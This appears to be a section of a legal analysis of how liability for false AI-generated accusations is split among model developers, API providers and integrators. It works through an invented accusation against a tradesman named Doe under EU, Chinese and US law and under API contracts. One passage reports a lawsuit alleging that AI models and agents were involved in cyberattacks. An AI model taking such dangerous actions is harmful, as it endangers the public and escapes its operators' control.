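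The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces its definitions. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for anything except private purposes. The Munich court also used this definition of a provider in its ruling against Google.

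In Doe's case, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The integrator is the provider of a system because it sells the reputation tool under its own name, and it is probably also a deployer. The customer looking for a plumber uses the tool privately and has no duties.

The Act has no separate category for a company that only hosts another company's model. The line between provider and deployer is also unclear when one firm orders a system from another. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, a 2025 analysis of the Act's definitions, notes that deciding how much control makes the ordering firm a provider takes careful interpretation. The German beauty clinic, which had a contractor build its chatbot, would face that question.

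Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give integrators documentation about those models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the documentation must give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and let them meet their own duties under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits and the acceptable use policies.

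Nothing on the list specifically requires an error rate, so a developer could argue that a general warning about hallucination is enough. An integrator choosing a model for a reputation tool needs to know how often it invents accusations against private people, and can fairly argue that it lacks a good understanding of the model without that figure. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so an integrator that downloads such a model may receive no documentation.

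The integrator also has a labelling duty, because providers of systems that generate text must mark that text as artificial in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the dates as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones. The mark would show that a machine wrote the paragraph about Doe, but not whether the conviction is real.

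The Act requires a suitable level of accuracy only for high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. A tool that helps a homeowner choose a plumber probably isn't high-risk.

### When a new purpose moves the duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. It also made the rules on sharing information more specific.

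Suppose a building company buys the reputation tool and adapts it to screen job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so this change of purpose would make the building company the provider of the adapted system. A company also takes over a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one.

The reputation firm would no longer count as the provider of the adapted system, but it would have to help the building company comply by supplying technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. For instance, if its search often confused people with the same name, it would have to disclose that. It could avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system.

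The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools and services, specifying the information, access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. Under the amendments, failing to make these agreements or to help a new provider can lead to fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

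These rules would close several of the gaps where information about Doe gets lost, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. An integrator whose system is not high-risk has to negotiate for the same information, often with a much larger company.

Fine-tuning a model rarely shifts the developer's duties to the company that does it. The European Commission suggested in 2025 guidelines that a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An integrator that trains a model on 5,000 profiles of tradespeople would use far less. The integrator could make the model more likely to invent details without taking on a model provider's duties, though it would still be the provider of its own tool.

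When different companies build the model and the product, different regulators can also supervise them. The Commission's AI Office supervises a system when the same corporate group developed both the system and its model, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. It would therefore oversee both Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. For the reputation tool, the Commission would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the tool. The amendments let the AI Office order a company under its supervision to keep relevant data and documents, which would help an investigator compare a model's reply with the displayed text.

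### A duty to prevent intimate images

The EU has gone much further on one kind of harmful content. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual material of children, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without much technical work and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

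The European Parliament and Council list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The measures must match the state of the art and either prevent the system from generating the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it will. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so a deployer that generates an image by accident isn't responsible, even if the provider left out the safeguards.

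Part of this ban depends on whether the person in an image consented, which a filter can't determine from the image. The European Parliament and Council expect providers of systems designed to make intimate images lawfully to have reliable means of collecting and demonstrating consent. A similar rule for accusations would require the reputation tool to hold a matching court record before it displayed a conviction. The Act contains no such rule, and one would interfere more with the product than a ban on nude images would, since a reputation tool can't do its job without discussing people's conduct.

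### Product liability without reputation

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Software now counts as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to the preamble, this is true whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI system's provider counts as a manufacturer. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to work. The integrator would therefore be the tool's manufacturer, and a hosted language model would probably be a component.

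If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the product's manufacturer or the component's. For example, if an AI model controlling a boiler caused it to scald someone, the victim could sue the boiler's maker or the model's developer without first proving how to split the blame. The developer could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the boiler's design or from instructions the boiler's maker gave the developer.

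A contract can't reduce what either company owes the victim. The company that pays the victim can try to recover money from the other under national law. The directive lets a small software supplier agree in advance with its customer that the customer won't try to recover money from it. This doesn't help the reputation firm, which is a small manufacturer buying from a large supplier.

Doe can't use these rules to claim for his damaged reputation, because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The preamble adds that purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, so losing a job because a customer read about an invented conviction isn't enough. Only individuals can claim, which would exclude a company such as Wolf River Electric.

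If the accusation caused Doe to develop depression, he would have suffered a harm the directive lists and could seek compensation for the income he lost as a result. But the directive treats software as a product and does not treat information as one, which would be another obstacle. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that an inaccurate health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Doe would have to persuade a court that the false sentence was a malfunction of the software and not just wrong information.

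The exclusion is unfortunate because the directive's rules of evidence would suit Doe's case well. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose its records, and if the company fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by listing everything that might go wrong. Doe could still rely on defamation or data protection law, which the directive leaves intact, but without these presumptions.

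### China's rules for services offered through an API

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They define a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer a generative service, including through an API. A company that hosts a model and a company that builds a public app on it can therefore both be providers, but a developer that only trains the model is not one.

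A provider is legally responsible as a producer of online content. It must not infringe other people's right to their reputation, and it must take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. If it discovers illegal content, the provider must stop generating and transmitting that content, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. It must also give people a convenient way to complain.

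A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for part of this. In tests before launch, at least 90 percent of sampled outputs had to be acceptable. The service had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Limiting both kinds of error is sensible, but a service can pass these tests without anyone measuring how often it invents criminal convictions for tradespeople.

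The rules also require public apps that call a registered model to display the model's name and registration number, so Doe could identify the company supplying the model without the integrator's help. But the same system enforces political censorship. A provider with a broad duty to prevent illegal content has a strong reason to suppress accurate criticism, including criticism of a powerful company.

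### American law

Section 230, part of a 1996 U.S. federal law, protects websites from liability for information that someone else provides. A website that displays a customer's defamatory review is normally not liable for it, even after the person defamed complains. If the same protection covered AI output, a complaint about defamatory output would no longer put a company at legal risk.

The protection doesn't cover anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. A developer or API provider whose model writes a sentence about Doe therefore seems to have a weak claim to protection. The integrator probably shares responsibility for the content because it asked for "any legal trouble", chose the documents and edited the reply, though it could argue that the sentence came from another company's model. Its claim to protection would be much stronger if the tool displayed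 a customer's review word for word.

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a language model composes. OpenAI won Mark Walters's defamation suit on three other grounds. An integrator would be unwise to rely on Section 230 instead of checking the model's output.

Some states have begun to distinguish between the companies in an AI supply chain. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, defines developers and deployers separately but applies many of the same prohibitions to both. Most of these prohibitions cover intentional misuse, such as encouraging self-harm or crime. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so Doe couldn't sue under it. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that gives developers and deployers fuller, separate sets of duties, but only for systems that influence important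 decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

A California law may matter more to people in Doe's position. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made this kind of argument about its chatbot. But each of the three companies can still argue that another one caused the error.

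*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models and agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The case concerns dangerous actions by AI systems, not defamation, but a ruling on adequate safeguards could influence what courts expect of developers generally.

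### What API contracts require

Contracts are more explicit than most of these laws about who checks the output. The table summarises the standard commercial terms that three API providers used in 2025. Providers revise these terms often and negotiate different ones with large customers.

| | Checking output | Claims the provider covers | Claims the customer covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Customer evaluates accuracy and suitability | Intellectual property | Its application, its inputs and breaches of OpenAI's policies |
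| Anthropic | Customer decides whether output is suitable and needs human review | Intellectual property | Its inputs and breaches of Anthropic's usage policy |
| Google Cloud | Customer bears the risk of inaccurate output | Intellectual property | Its data, its application and breaches of Google's usage policy |

A provider covers a claim through an indemnity, which is a promise to pay for the defence and the damages when an outsider sues the integrator. The provider will normally pay if a photographer sues because the model reproduced protected work, but the integrator has no such promise to rely on if someone sues because the model falsely said they had a criminal conviction. Anthropic warns customers in its terms not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently.

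The contract may instead require the integrator to indemnify the API provider. Doe never signed the contract, so it doesn't stop him from suing the provider. If he sued, a provider with terms like OpenAI's could demand that the integrator pay because the claim arose from the integrator's application, even if the integrator is a much smaller company and the provider's model made up the statement. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also prohibited defamation, which would strengthen that demand.

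Suing the provider for breach of contract wouldn't help the integrator much. The terms offer little or no guarantee of accuracy, and they generally limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the integrator spends $6,000 a year on the API and Doe wins $100,000, the integrator could recover at most $6,000 from the provider.

Providers can use contracts to encourage checking. OpenAI and Google withhold their copyright indemnity from customers who switch off or ignore the relevant filters. Microsoft offers similar protection to customers of its Azure service who put required safeguards in place and test them. A provider could likewise cover defamation claims for integrators that run a claim checker on every accusation. Having to price that promise would also give the provider a financial reason to make its model invent fewer accusations. Providers may have avoided this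 because copying is easier to detect than falsehood, and because an integrator's searches and editing can cause a false accusation without any fault in the model.

API providers reserve the right to suspend customers who break their policies. This gives them strong power over a small firm whose only product depends on the API, but a provider has to learn about a violation before it can act. Its filters won't detect a calmly worded accusation against Doe, and the standard terms give him no right to make the provider investigate.

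### Shared-responsibility models and mandatory safeguards

Cloud companies also publish diagrams that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Microsoft's AI diagram has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. A customer that builds an application on a hosted model takes on more work than one that buys a finished assistant. Amazon's diagram has five levels, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch, and the customer's responsibilities grow at each level.

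These diagrams are useful for finding tasks that nobody has taken on. They come from computer security, where a task such as updating a server usually belongs to whoever controls the server. Checking a statement about Doe is harder to assign this way, because the facts about him may not be in any layer. The diagrams also create no duty towards him, and if a diagram conflicts with the contract, the contract determines what the companies owe each other.

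The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, argues in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) that developers should require the companies using their models to have safeguards. This report calls those companies integrators, though the Center calls them deployers. In August 2024, the Center reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had adopted all of its recommendations. Its main complaint was that developers protected users of their own chatbots better than users of other companies' products built on the same models.

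It gave priority to four changes:

| Proposed requirement | How it would help Doe |
| --- | --- |
| Users can report bad output to both the developer and the integrator | A customer who doubted the accusation could alert both companies |
| Safety tools are on by default and mandatory | Very little, unless the tools include a claim checker |
| Developers publish standard reports on violations and enforcement | Integrators could compare models if the reports counted false accusations |
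| Developers give integrators clear safety documentation | The integrator would be more likely to set up its checks correctly |

Reporting is the most valuable of the four for claim-level harm. The Center's example is My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Users could report its answers to Snapchat, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft required companies using its models to pass such reports on. If the same accusation against Doe appeared in five reputation tools, a requirement to forward every report would give the API provider a chance to notice the pattern.

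But the proposal is for people who use AI products, and Doe doesn't use the tool whose output defames him. His customer has no reason to report a sentence she believes. The reporting channel would have to be open to anyone named in the output, and the companies would need a way to verify complaints. Otherwise, a dishonest competitor could use the channel to remove accurate praise.

The case for mandatory safety tools is stronger for content harm. A developer can build a threat filter once and require every customer to use it, with little effect on most products. The Center acknowledges that no tool catches everything. It found that only Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken its filters before allowing the change. No single filter for accusations would suit every product, but a developer could require any product that reports on named people to match identities and keep evidence for each accusation.

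### What each company would owe Doe

The table lists the duties the three companies would have if the reputation tool operated under each of these regimes. It assumes that the API provider hosts a model that another company developed.

| | Developer | API provider | Integrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Document the model's abilities and limits | No clear duty for hosting alone | Mark the text as AI-generated |
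| EU product liability | None for reputation alone | None for reputation alone | None for reputation alone |
| China's Interim Measures | None, unless it also offers a service | Prevent harm to reputation, handle complaints, stop and correct illegal output | The same as the API provider |
| American defamation law | Depends on whether it published the statement and was at fault | The same test | The same test, with the clearest case for publication |
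| Typical API contract | None to Doe | None to Doe | None to Doe, but it must check the output |

In Europe, Doe would do better to rely on national defamation or personality law, as the Munich publishers did, than on the AI Act. The Act might still help him indirectly, because if an integrator had received documentation that the model tends to invent accusations, it could hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable.

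In the United States, his lawyer would probably sue the integrator first, since it displayed the sentence. The contract would be useful evidence, because the integrator had agreed to evaluate the output and the provider had warned it that statements might be false. If the integrator ran no check, those terms would make it harder for the integrator to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

Only the Chinese rules clearly require the API provider to act once it discovers that a statement is illegal. If Doe proved to the provider that the conviction was invented, the provider would have to stop its model from generating the accusation. This could protect him in all five tools instead of just the one he knew about.
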